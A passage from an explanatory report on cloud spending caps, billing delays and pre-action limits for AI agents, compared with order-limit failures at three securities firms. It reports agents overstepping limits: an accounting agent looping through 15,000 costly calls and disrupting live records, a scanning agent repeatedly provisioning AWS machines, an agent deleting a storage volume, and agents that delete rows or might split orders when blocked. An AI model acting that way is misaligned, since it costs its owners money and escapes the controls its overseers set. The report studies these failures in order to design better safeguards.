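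Providers know about usage much sooner. AWS's activity log shows within minutes that somebody has started a virtual machine. A provider can estimate the cost early by multiplying the recorded usage by the list price, and Google does this for some of its caps. The estimate leaves out discounts, so a customer who pays 30% below list price and sets a $1,000 cap will hit it after spending $700.

Estimates can also be badly wrong. In July 2026, AWS showed some customers inflated estimated charges, including $2.5 billion for a customer who owed 19 cents (Dina, 2026, *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges*). A configuration change had corrupted the data that AWS uses to convert units (Heaton, 2026, *AWS's own alarms saw the problem coming, and still didn't stop it*). The fault didn't affect invoices, but a cap that acted on those estimates would have shut down a project that had spent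 19 cents.

### Alerts and caps

Many customers have only an alert, which is a soft limit, but treat it as a cap. In *Good news! AWS === FML refund!*, a developer describes a $20 AWS billing alarm that arrived when the bill was already $1,102. AWS later refunded 83% of the bill.

An alert is slow because the billing system has to notice the spending, and then a person has to read the message and act on it. In *A billing alert is not a spending limit* (2026), Heaton gives the example of an email that goes out at midnight on a Saturday and that nobody reads until Monday. Quick detection doesn't help unless it triggers a response. During the July billing fault, AWS's alarms detected the problem within eight minutes, but they neither stopped the process nor notified the engineers, who began investigating about four and a half hours later, after customers complained.

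Large companies overspend in the same way. *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon itself spent $1.8 million on a job for the AI model Claude that ran 860% over budget and failed. If 860% is the amount above the budget, the budget was about $190,000.

### An accounting agent that spent $50,000 in under an hour

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy, describes an agent that spent much faster than that. Churchill (2026) retells the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial services company had assigned the agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounting ledger, with permission to read and change its internal billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value, a marker that normally means a field is empty. It called a tool to reformat the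 record, and the tool failed.

The agent then kept trying to correct the record. It made more than 15,000 calls to expensive services in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. Nobody had attacked the company or tampered with the agent.

Churchill concludes that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the problem. That may be true of tests that imitate an attacker, but an ordinary trial could have caught it if the test ledger had contained one corrupted record and the harness had made the formatting tool fail. The agent might well have started looping there too. Its owners might not have noticed, though, because a loop that makes only a few calls a minute on a test system costs very little.

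### How far spending goes past a cap

Suppose a company sets a cap of *C* dollars, the agent spends *r* dollars a minute, and the provider learns of spending *d* minutes after it happens. When the agent's real spending reaches *C*, the provider's figure shows only what the agent had spent *d* minutes earlier. The provider's figure reaches *C* after another *d* minutes, and by then the agent has spent a further *r* × *d* dollars:

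overshoot = *r* × *d*

total spending = *C* + *r* × *d*

The accounting agent spent about $50,000 in less than 60 minutes, so *r* was at least $833 a minute. With a ten-minute delay, the overshoot would have been more than $8,300. The ten-minute figure is an assumption, since Churchill doesn't name the company's cloud provider, but it is realistic. Google puts the delay at about ten minutes for a cap on its Gemini API, the service through which programs use its Gemini models, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*. The customer pays for anything spent during the delay.

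Suppose the company had first tried the agent at one call a minute. The 15,000 calls cost about $3.33 each, so at the same price the trial would have spent about $3.33 a minute and overshot the cap by about $33. The live agent made at least 250 calls a minute, so the scale ratio for call rate is at least 250, and the overshoot grows by the same factor.

The overshoot doesn't depend on the size of the cap. Lowering the cap from $10,000 to $1,000 reduces the total by $9,000, but the agent still goes $8,300 over. An owner can use a trial to measure the delay and estimate the live overshoot from it. If a $100 trial cap stopped the agent at $133, dividing the $33 overshoot by the spending rate of $3.33 a minute gives a delay of about ten minutes, which the owner can multiply by the live rate. The $33 itself doesn't predict the live overshoot, either as a dollar amount or as a share of the cap.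 The estimate works only if the provider's delay is about as long under heavy use as under light use.

Google advises customers to set a cap "slightly below" the most they can afford, because enforcement isn't instantaneous. That margin would have been too small for the accounting agent. If the company could afford to lose $10,000, it would have needed a cap of about $1,700. If it could afford to lose only $5,000, no cap with a ten-minute delay would have protected it, because the overshoot alone is more than $5,000.

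The remaining option is to make the agent spend more slowly. If the harness had allowed at most 15 calls a minute at $3.33 each, spending could not have exceeded $50 a minute, and the overshoot would have been $500. The harness counts the calls itself, so it can enforce this limit without waiting for the billing system. The limit has to apply to all copies of the agent together, because ten copies at 15 calls a minute would bring the overshoot back up to $5,000.

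A spending cap also would not have prevented any disrupted transactions before it took effect. At its average rate, the agent made at least 2,500 calls in ten minutes, and it had permission to change live records the whole time.

### A network scan that cost $6,531

Besides making expensive calls, an agent can spend money by starting something that keeps incurring charges. One did this in May 2026 while trying to scan DN42, a network where hobbyists practise the routing techniques that internet providers use. Lan Tian, a participant in the network, describes the case in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026).

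On 9 May the agent asked DN42's administrators to register it so it could index the network. It said that its instructions barred it from writing code in shared repositories and its AWS key would expire the following week. According to InfoQ, the operator had restricted what the agent could write but had given it full access to AWS.

The agent decided the scan needed five large virtual machines, each with 48 virtual processors, plus other AWS services. It planned to scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity", although most of the network runs on small rented servers. It then applied its set-up template repeatedly, and each time AWS created another copy of the equipment. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. DN42 participants estimated that a $5-a-month server could have run the scan. They also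 misled the agent for fun and tried to waste its AWS traffic, so they may have caused part of the bill.

If an agent keeps duplicating equipment, its spending rate rises during the delay. Suppose each copy costs $10 an hour and the agent adds one every hour. It spends $10 in the first hour and $240 in the twenty-fourth. The day's total is $3,000, compared with $240 for a single copy. A one-hour trial would have cost $10 and shown no sign of the duplication. The simple formula understates the overshoot here because *r* is the rate when spending reaches the cap, and the rate keeps rising afterwards.

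InfoQ pairs this incident with one caused by stolen access keys. Attackers used a three-person agency's keys to run Claude models, and the agency, which normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, was charged $14,000 in a single day. It had built a chatbot on a cheap model and expected it to cost less than $100, but its keys worked for every model that AWS offered. The attackers' usage went through the same slow billing process as an agent's would.

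The table applies the formula to these cases. The rates for the network scan and the stolen keys assume even spending over 24 hours.

| Case | Spending per minute | Overshoot with a 10-minute delay | Overshoot with a 24-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial at one $3.33 call a minute | $3.33 | $33 | $4,800 |
| Network scan | $4.54 | $45 | $6,531 |
| Stolen keys | $9.72 | $97 | $14,000 |
| Accounting agent | $833 | $8,333 | $1.2 million |

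The last figure assumes the accounting agent kept spending for a full day. It actually finished within an hour, so a cap that relied on day-old data would not have affected it. For the network scan, cutting the delay to ten minutes would have removed nearly all the overshoot. The thieves probably spent faster than the average suggests. If they used up the $14,000 in three hours, a ten-minute delay would have cost the agency nearly $800.

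### What AWS and Google now offer

For years, neither company had a general spending cap of its own. AWS released an add-on tool in September 2024, at first only for virtual machines. According to AWS, the tool sends an email at 80% of the budget and takes automatic action at 90%, leaving the last 10% for charges that continue. On a $1,000 budget, that is $100, which the accounting agent would have spent in about seven seconds.

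Google and AWS both introduced built-in spending caps in 2026. Google announced its caps on 28 July (Nambi, 2026, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*), and AWS followed on 16 September. In the table, a project is a container for related services and data within a customer's account.

| | AWS spend limit | Google Cloud spend cap |
|---|---|---|
| Available to | a limited number of customers, on paid plans | direct customers of Google Cloud, launched as a public preview |
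| Covers | a whole project, for up to ten projects | one service in one project |
| When spending reaches the limit | stops all the project's resources | blocks new requests to that service |
| What continues | storage of the project's data | requests already in progress, virtual machines, storage, other services |
| Stated delay | none given | "within minutes" for AI services |
| Ends when | the owner raises the limit | somebody lifts the cap, or a new month begins |

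Google's caps cover only four services, two for using its AI models and two for running a customer's own code. They would not have stopped the network scan, because most of the scan's spending was on virtual machines. The AWS limit would have covered those machines, since it stops the whole project.

Google's spending caps also apply to each service separately. The Gemini API and the Agent Platform both provide Gemini models, so if an owner caps only one, an agent with access to both can keep spending through the other.

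The shorter delay applies only where Google can estimate the cost early. For other services, the cap relies on the ordinary cost data, which can take a day to arrive. Requests already in progress also run to completion after the cap takes effect. If the accounting agent had 50 calls in progress at $3.33 each, they would add about $167.

AWS doesn't state a delay, but it describes the limit as "the most you'll pay per month" for a project, and its rules for restarting a paused project mention "usage that was not charged". This wording suggests that AWS may absorb at least some of the overshoot, whereas Google explicitly charges the customer for it. If AWS does absorb it, the owner doesn't pay for the overshoot, but a malfunctioning agent still has the same extra minutes to do other damage.

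#### Controls that depend on a forecast

AWS offers three optional controls that act before a project reaches its spending limit. It can block the creation of new resources about seven days before the date it expects the project to reach the limit, pause idle resources about five days before, and pause the most expensive active resources about four days before.

Controls that take effect before a project reaches its spending limit suit a bill that grows steadily. Suppose a project has a $400 monthly limit and has spent $10 a day for ten days. It has $300 left and won't reach the limit this month at that rate, so none of the early controls takes effect. If an agent in the project then starts spending $833 a minute, it uses up the $300 in 22 seconds.

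The early controls can also do damage. To pause an expensive virtual machine, AWS saves copies of its disks and deletes the machine. If the expense is reserved capacity for a model the customer has trained further, AWS deletes both the capacity and the trained model, so the customer has to train it again. When a project reaches the limit, AWS keeps the data for 90 days, then permanently deletes it if the owner has done nothing.

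#### Who can raise or lift a cap

A cap is a hard limit only if the agent can't change it. On AWS, a project's owner can change the limit at any time, and raising it restarts a paused project. Google requires a specific permission to lift a cap. An agent whose credential has those powers can raise or lift the cap itself, in the same way that the PocketOS agent removed a storage volume.

People can also disable Google's caps by accident. If somebody lifts a cap on 3 June because the service has stopped working, the cap won't take effect again until 1 July unless they also raise its amount. Google also deletes a project's caps when the project moves to a different billing account. A company that pays for trials from one account and live services from another could therefore test an agent with a cap, move the project, and run the agent live without one.

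Another gap is that the block imposed by a cap now ends automatically when a new month begins, whereas Google's launch post described a cap that stayed in force until somebody lifted it. An agent that hits its cap on 30 June and is still retrying its requests at midnight can spend the full amount again on 1 July.

#### Prepaid credit

Many AI providers sell credit in advance and let customers turn off automatic top-ups, which Heaton calls "a hard cap by another name". Others offer a monthly limit on each access key. In *Set a cap on overage spend, or pre-pay for it*, Ramakrishnan announced both kinds of control for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Teams can cap what they spend beyond their plan, and individual developers can pay for extra usage up front. Previously, users learned what extra usage cost only after they had spent the money.

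Prepayment limits what the provider can collect without asking again, but the formula still applies if the provider is slow to reduce the balance. If the provider lets requests through for ten minutes after the credit has run out, customers who rely on prepaid credit need to know whether it absorbs the cost of those requests or bills them for it later.

### Limits that act before the money is spent

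The delay matters much less if a limit applies to the action instead of the bill. Churchill recommends that the harness check a total budget and a rate cap before every paid call and block any call that would exceed either. The exact cost of a call isn't known in advance because it depends on how much text the model writes, but the harness can set aside the largest possible cost before the call and return the unused part afterwards. It also has to subtract the money set aside for calls still in progress. Otherwise, if $10 is left and an agent sends 50 calls of $3.33 at once, all 50 may pass the check and cost about $167. A written instruction to keep costs low would not replace these checks, since the agent can lose it during compaction.

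Churchill also argues that an agent should stop and ask a person when it can't resolve an error. For the accounting agent, the harness could have counted failures on the same record and ended the run after, say, five. That would have been cheaper than any spending cap and would have limited the changes to live records, if the harness recognised the repeated attempts as the same failure.

Cloud accounts can enforce similar limits on equipment. Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who described the stolen-key case, recommends a rule that blocks expensive types of virtual machine. AWS checks the rule whenever somebody tries to start a machine, so it would have blocked the network scanner's first set. But the rule is a per-action limit, and an agent that kept copying smaller machines could still run up a large bill.

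Schmidt and InfoQ also recommend alerts on actions, such as a message whenever somebody starts a large machine. The message arrives within minutes instead of a day, but a person still has to respond. Rules that deny an action would have blocked the calls they covered, but alerts would not have blocked any, so InfoQ overstates the case when it concludes that both incidents "would have ended as blocked API calls" under existing controls. A person would have had plenty of time to respond to the network scan. At the accounting agent's speed, taking 15 minutes to read the message and stop the agent would have cost another $12,500.

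### Whether caps should be on by default

Willison argues that every service that charges by use should have a hard spending cap on by default. Agents make it easy to set up software that costs money, even for people who don't know how much it will cost, and a customer who is asleep won't see an email warning until they wake up. He would let customers remove the cap, but only by ticking a prominent box that says they accept the charges.

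The main objection is that a cap can take a working service offline. *The Sky's the Limit* (2023) lists this as a drawback of spending limits, along with the difficulty of choosing the right figure. If a sudden rush of customers drives up a shop's cloud costs, a cap would close the shop at its busiest moment. Willison replies that he expects most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, though he cites no survey. This is plausible for a hobby project or an internal tool, but a shop that takes $50,000 on its best day would lose more from the outage than from the bill.

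Because that shop could tick the box, the objection counts more against compulsory caps than against default ones. Choosing the default amount is still a problem. AWS addresses this by rejecting any limit below $20 or its own estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher, so that ordinary variation is unlikely to trigger the limit. But the estimate takes the previous month's spending into account, and if that was high, it becomes the minimum. Under this rule, a customer whose agent wasted $6,500 in May could not set a limit below about $6,500 in June.

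AWS recommends its spending limits for "experimentation, learning, and sandbox workloads", and for live services only where a brief pause is acceptable. An owner who follows that advice may test an agent with a cap and then remove the cap for live use, when the agent has the most work and can spend the fastest. Even if the cap worked, a trial without overspending would not show how much the agent would spend in live use.

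Heaton's advice avoids much of the conflict. He suggests sorting services into those that should stop at a limit and those that must stay up, and giving each automated tool its own access key and its own limit. The shop's website could then run without a cap while the agent that updates its stock list has one, so if the agent gets stuck and reaches its cap, it stops and the website stays open. For services that must stay up, he recommends an alert that reaches more than one person outside working hours and names who may act on it.

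This is harder when the agent is the service, for example when it answers the shop's customers. Stopping it leaves customers without answers, and leaving it running could cost another $833 a minute. A rate cap set somewhat above the agent's spending rate in the busiest normal hour would let it keep answering while limiting what it can spend before someone intervenes. If the agent normally costs at most $2 a minute and the harness limits it to $5 a minute, a fault that starts on Friday evening and goes unnoticed for 60 hours costs up to $18,000. At $833 a minute, the same 60 hours would cost about $3 million.

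## Order limits at three securities firms

Securities firms face the same problem as the owner of a fast-spending agent, because a broker's computers can commit billions of dollars in minutes. Many of their safeguards are pre-trade limits, which check an order before it reaches an exchange. For example, a firm might refuse any single order for more than 10,000 shares. Such a limit doesn't depend on billing data that arrives later, so in principle orders can't exceed it.

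Three large firms sent badly mistaken orders to the market despite having limits in place. Merrill Lynch set its limits too high to be effective. Knight Capital had a limit that wasn't connected to the software sending the orders. Citigroup limited the size of the order for each stock but had no hard limit on the total.

### The Market Access Rule

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 1,000 points within minutes, then recovered much of the loss. That November the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies it to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) summarises what such a broker has to do:

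- It must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a total credit or capital threshold set in advance.
- It must block orders that are probably mistakes because their price or size is out of bounds, or because they duplicate other orders. The size check has to cover bursts of orders as well as single ones.
- It must review at least once a year whether these controls are effective, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

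The rule thus covers both single orders and totals. It requires "appropriate" thresholds and "reasonably designed" controls, but each firm chooses its own numbers. A single figure for every broker would be far too high for some and too low for others, but a firm that chooses its own can install every required control with thresholds so high that no realistic mistake would reach them.

### Merrill Lynch's limits were too high

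Merrill Lynch, the brokerage arm of Bank of America, disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill allowed orders of up to 5 million shares, or 63 days' normal trading. Some of its other limits were as high as 25 million shares, and Merrill cut those to 50,000 after the SEC began investigating.

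SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* describes four hard limits, which checked an order's number of shares, its value, its price and whether it was a duplicate. The value limit was $250 million for most orders from the desk serving large institutions.

#### The Anadarko order

The best-documented case is from 17 May 2013. Markets Media's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* and Fortune's *Bank of America Has to Pay $15.5 Million for Causing ‘Mini-Flash Crashes’* (2016) give these details:

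1. With less than a minute of trading left, a Merrill trader entered an order to sell 400,000 shares of the oil company Anadarko at whatever price buyers would pay. This was about 12% of the stock's average daily volume, which must therefore have been about 3.3 million shares.
2. The trader worried that part of the order was stuck. Without cancelling it, the trader entered another order for 150,000 shares and told the trading software to sell them aggressively.
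3. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent, mostly in the last second of trading.
4. The exchanges cancelled every trade at or below $87.56.

Merrill's limit for this stock was 10 million shares, 25 times the size of the first order and about three days of normal trading. The two orders totaled 550,000 shares worth just under $50 million, so a $250 million value limit would not have stopped them either.

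A lower limit on order size would have stopped the first order, but the trader wanted to sell 400,000 shares, and the market could probably have absorbed them over a full day. The mistake was selling so many in under a minute. If Anadarko's trading had been spread evenly over a 6.5-hour day, 550,000 shares would have been about an hour's trading. Trading is usually heavier near the close, so they probably represented less than an hour's trading. Even so, a limit based on a day's volume does not depend on how much of the day is left.

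A price limit would have been a better safeguard against this mistake. The exchanges' cut-off of $87.56 was 3% below the starting price, so a rule against selling more than 3% below the latest price would have prevented nearly all the trades they later cancelled. Merrill's duplicate check would probably not have helped, because the two orders were for different numbers of shares.

SEC Actions describes two other cases in which speed was the problem. A customer wanted to buy 200,000 shares of Tyco over a day, but a trader sent the whole order for immediate execution. The price rose 4% in less than two seconds. Merrill used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of the software company Qualys, and the price fell more than 99%, also in less than two seconds.

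A limit of 50,000 shares would have blocked all of these orders. It would also have blocked the Tyco order as the customer intended it, unless Merrill applied the limit after its software had split the order. The limit would then have allowed the many small orders that make up a day-long purchase, but blocked an unsplit order for immediate execution of 200,000 shares.

#### Reviews that confirmed the limits worked

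Merrill reviewed its controls periodically and concluded that they were working as expected. According to SEC Actions, the reviews never considered whether the thresholds were too high to be effective. Testing at the threshold, as Hamburg and Roman recommend for the purchasing agent, would not have revealed that they were too high either. The limit would have blocked an order for 10,000,001 shares and allowed one for 10,000,000, as the firm intended, but it would still have let through every mistake described above.

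Merrill had evidence that its limits were too loose. Between July 2011 and October 2014, it asked the exchanges more than 200 times to cancel trades as clearly erroneous, an average of more than once a week. Each request concerned an error that had got past its controls. The SEC found that senior managers of the business units had chosen many of the thresholds, as quoted in the finance publication CFO. Those managers would have had to handle complaints whenever a limit blocked a genuine order, which may explain why they set the limits so high.

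Merrill settled with the SEC and the exchanges without admitting or denying their findings. A Bank of America spokesman told Reuters that most of the erroneous trades had been cancelled and that the bank knew of no clients who had been harmed.

### Knight Capital's limit was not connected to its orders

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its software received 212 small customer orders and made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill them. According to the SEC, the firm lost more than $460 million.

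The fault was in the router, the program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Knight had updated the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The code had counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't retest what remained. The new orders carried a marker that had formerly switched on the old code. On the eighth server the marker switched it on again, and without the counting function the code kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

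Knight had installed the update in stages over several days, which can serve as a small trial. But the exchange's programme did not begin until 1 August, so presumably no real customer order could use the new feature before then. The staged installation tested whether the servers kept running, but not how they handled the new orders.

#### A $2 million limit and a $6.65 billion position

The unwanted shares went into an internal account with a $2 million limit on its gross position, which is the value of shares owned plus the value of shares sold but still owed to buyers. By the end, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed buyers about $3.15 billion of other shares. The gross position was about $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the limit.

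The limit had no effect because Knight had not linked the account to any automatic control on the firm's total exposure. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions after the trades had taken place, and a person had to watch the screen. The tool didn't show the limits or raise an alarm when a position exceeded one, so that person had to remember each limit. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account collected shares from several sources. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate that morning.

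If the position grew at an even rate, it grew by about $2.5 million a second and passed the $2 million limit within the first second. Even with a ten-second delay, an automatic link to order entry would have limited the overshoot to about $25 million. Knight might have found $2 million too low for an automatic stop on an account with so many uses, but a firm-wide threshold of $100 million would still have halted trading after about 40 seconds.

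A simpler check, with no dollar threshold, would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The SEC criticised Knight for not making this comparison. On average, each of the 212 customer orders led to about 19,000 trades. A program that compared the shares traded with the shares the customer had ordered could have stopped the router as soon as it exceeded the first order, whatever that order's size. Another part of Knight's system detected that the orders were complete but didn't pass this information to the router.

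#### Warnings and earlier incidents

Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the router and the old code. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once the trouble began, technicians tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old code there too and made the problem worse.

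Knight had lost money through a similar gap less than a year earlier. In October 2011 it ran a weekend disaster recovery test with artificial data. One desk was still using that data when trading began on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, changed how it responded to trades and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. When Knight assessed its compliance with the Market Access Rule, it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they functioned. The monitoring tool presumably passed because it displayed positions as designed, but Knight didn't consider in the assessment that the tool could not stop an order.

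### Citigroup limited each stock but not the total

Citigroup's London brokerage had several layers of working limits, which stopped most of a mistaken order, but the part that got through was still about 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. Their reports, both titled *Final Notice* (2024), trace the order from one system to the next.

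On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one field for the basket's dollar value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to roughly $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

The trader then checked a field that normally displayed the value of the basket. That field relied on a data feed that was unavailable that morning, so the software had substituted a price of −1. Multiplied by 58 million units, this gave −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen displayed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

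#### The limits in the order system

The order system had both soft and hard limits. The last column shows the hard limits that Citigroup introduced or lowered within two weeks of the incident:

| Quantity | Soft limit | Hard limit on 2 May | Hard limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the order for one stock | $50 million | $2 billion | $250 million |
| Number of shares in the order for one stock | none reported | 200 million | no change reported |
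| Order for one stock, as a share of its average daily volume | 30% | none for this type of order | 95% |
| Value of the whole basket | $100 million | none | $4 billion |

The basket contained 349 stocks, so the average order was about $1.3 billion, below the hard limit of $2 billion per stock. A basket that size could have reached $698 billion without any order exceeding the limit. The purchasing agent's five $90 orders passed a $100 limit in the same way. Even under the new limit of $250 million per stock, a 349-stock basket could total $87 billion, so the basket as a whole also needed a limit.

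Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on the whole basket since May 2013. In 2022 the limit was $4 billion, and the firm had never extended it to Europe. The FCA found that this limit would have cancelled the entire order. It would have worked even though it was 69 times the intended sale, because the mistaken basket was 111 times the limit. But a limit that loose catches only enormous mistakes. If the trader had entered $580 million, ten times the intended amount, only soft limits would have applied.

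#### From $444 billion to $1.4 billion

| Stage | Orders (one per stock) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on to the trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected there on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for trading | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
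| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The regulators' reports give two figures for how much Citigroup's controls blocked before trading began. The lower figure, $248 billion, counts only what the order system blocked. The higher one, $255 billion, also includes seven orders, worth $7 billion, that the trading system rejected on arrival because data was missing or markets were closed for the holiday. The Prudential Regulation Authority reports that $196 billion reached the trading system, which implies the lower figure. The FCA also uses the $196 billion and $248 billion figures, but elsewhere it reports that controls stopped $255 billion and that $189 billion went on to trade.

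The trading system released the orders gradually over the day, which limited the damage more than any single threshold did. It sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, or about $100 million a minute. At that rate it passed the intended $58 million in about 35 seconds. The trader noticed a wrong position at 09:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. The delay probably added around $350 million to the sales.

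An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. One control was supposed to suspend trading in any stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the control's threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and never reviewed it afterwards. On 2 May this control suspended only eight orders. Both regulators concluded that the old 5% threshold would have reduced the sales.

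#### More warnings than anyone could read

The order system displayed 711 warnings in one box, with 18 visible at a time. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 concerned hard limits and the rest soft ones. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and overrode them without scrolling down. The warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list, but it would have been little help because the missing data feed had left it without a figure.

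A shorter list might not have been enough. The next box displayed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Traders at Citigroup were used to dismissing such boxes. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader had told the firm that the limit warning appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Earlier that year, internal auditors had found that nobody in the European business was checking whether traders' overrides were appropriate. This fits the decline in attention that Anthropic measured with permission prompts, though we can't tell from one click why the trader dismissed the warning.

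The staff who monitored trading had a similar problem. The trading system produced 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million, for a team that was on leave that day. The desk covering for them was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and searching the news for the cause, and it didn't act on the alerts. Another team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, which hid most of the value involved. That team sent an email at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

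#### Each system tested separately

The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup had tested its controls one system at a time and had never followed an order through all the systems. European rules already required an annual self-assessment that included stress testing. The regulator concluded that tests of the whole chain could have revealed missing controls and inconsistent data.

Following an ordinary order through the chain would probably not have found these faults. A $58 million basket is below the $100 million soft limit, and spread over 349 stocks it averages about $166,000 each, far below every other value threshold. Unless some of the stocks were very thinly traded, it would have passed through every system without a warning about size. To find the gaps, testers had to send a far too large order through every system. A test with the data feed switched off would also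 have revealed the misleading −58,000,000 and the warning with no figure in it.

### Setting limits relative to normal volume

A fixed limit on the number of shares treats all stocks alike. Merrill's 5 million shares would have been about a day and a half of trading in Anadarko but 63 days of trading in the quieter stock. Many firms therefore also set limits as a percentage of a stock's average daily volume:

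| Limit | Stock that trades 79,000 shares a day | Anadarko (about 3.3 million shares a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million shares | 63 days' volume | 1.5 days' volume |
| 95% of daily volume | 75,000 shares | 3.2 million shares |
| 30% of daily volume | 24,000 shares | 1 million shares |
| 10% of daily volume | 7,900 shares | 330,000 shares |

Percentage limits adjust to each stock, but firms still have to choose the percentage. The order for 400,000 Anadarko shares would have passed a 30% limit but not a 10% one. At Citigroup, the FCA found that a hard limit of 95% would have blocked every order in the basket. The firm already applied that limit to orders that bypassed its trading algorithms.

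#### Genuine orders that a limit would block

A limit low enough to catch more mistakes will also stop more genuine orders. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to move its holdings from another bank. For one stock, this meant buying and selling 3.5 million shares, about one and a half times the normal daily volume, at the same closing price. The order was genuine, but a 95% limit would have rejected it.

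Blocking a genuine order can cause a loss. The exchange had its own limit of €20 million per order and rejected both the purchase and the matching sale in this transaction. Citigroup's staff noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and got the first part, 2 million shares, into the closing auction. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit worked correctly, but Citigroup's systems didn't split large orders automatically or show staff that the two rejected orders belonged together.

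Thinly traded stocks cause the most false alarms. If a stock trades 500 shares a day, a 30% limit is 150 shares, and many ordinary orders will exceed it. Traders who see that warning all day will learn to ignore it. One remedy is to apply the percentage only to orders above a minimum value, such as $50,000. Newly listed stocks have no average trading volume yet, so a firm has to choose a temporary figure.

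Averages also lag behind the market. On an exceptionally busy day, a limit based on the past month's average blocks orders that the market could easily absorb. On a public holiday, when fewer people trade, the same limit allows orders that are too large for the day.

A limit that depends on market data also needs a rule for missing data. Citigroup's trading system rejected some orders because data was missing, while the order system displayed a warning that the trader could override. Rejection is safer, but it stops all trading whenever a feed fails, so the firm needs a reliable feed or someone with authority to approve urgent orders by hand.

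To help choose a threshold, a firm can replay past orders and count how many genuine ones each candidate would have blocked and how many known mistakes it would have caught. At Merrill, the known mistakes would have come from its 200 or more requests to cancel trades. Past orders include few very large errors, so replaying them is more useful for estimating false alarms than for judging how well a limit would handle a case like Citigroup's.

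#### Keeping limits up to date

Like the 15% price threshold, a maximum order value at Citigroup drifted. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in one part of the firm changed it about 985 times without the required approval. Only 31 of these changes were reported as increases, so most may have been harmless, but nobody with the authority to approve them had checked.

A control can also stop working even if nobody changes its threshold. In January 2021 Citigroup's technicians switched off a set of checks that another system already performed. A software bug switched off three other controls at the same time, including the one that detected duplicate orders. Nobody noticed until May, when the firm began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The firm generated more than a million orders before staff stopped them. The exchange discovered the problem first,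 because Citigroup's monitoring relied on the disabled duplicate-order control to raise an alert. A test in December 2020 would have found all three controls working, a month before the bug switched them off.

### What applies to AI agents

No AI agent took part in any of these incidents. Traders made the mistakes at Merrill and Citigroup, and a technician's oversight activated conventional software at Knight. The cases therefore can't show how often an agent would make such errors, or whether it would have overridden Citigroup's warnings. They also don't show how often limits fail, because regulators investigate a firm when something has gone wrong and rarely publish an account of a limit that blocked a bad order.

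The limits would have the same weaknesses whoever sent the orders. A 10-million-share limit lets through a 400,000-share order from a trader, a router or an agent. An owner can compare an agent's limits with its normal activity, as the SEC compared Merrill's limits with daily trading. If a purchasing agent usually places $20 orders, a $10,000 card limit is 500 times its normal order, and a very expensive mistake could stay below it.

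Agents may also respond differently when a limit blocks them. In Kaya and colleagues' experiment, some agents that could not empty a table deleted its rows instead. A trading or purchasing agent might similarly split a rejected order into smaller ones, especially if it was told to complete the purchase. A limit on the total is therefore at least as important for an agent as it was for Citigroup's trader.

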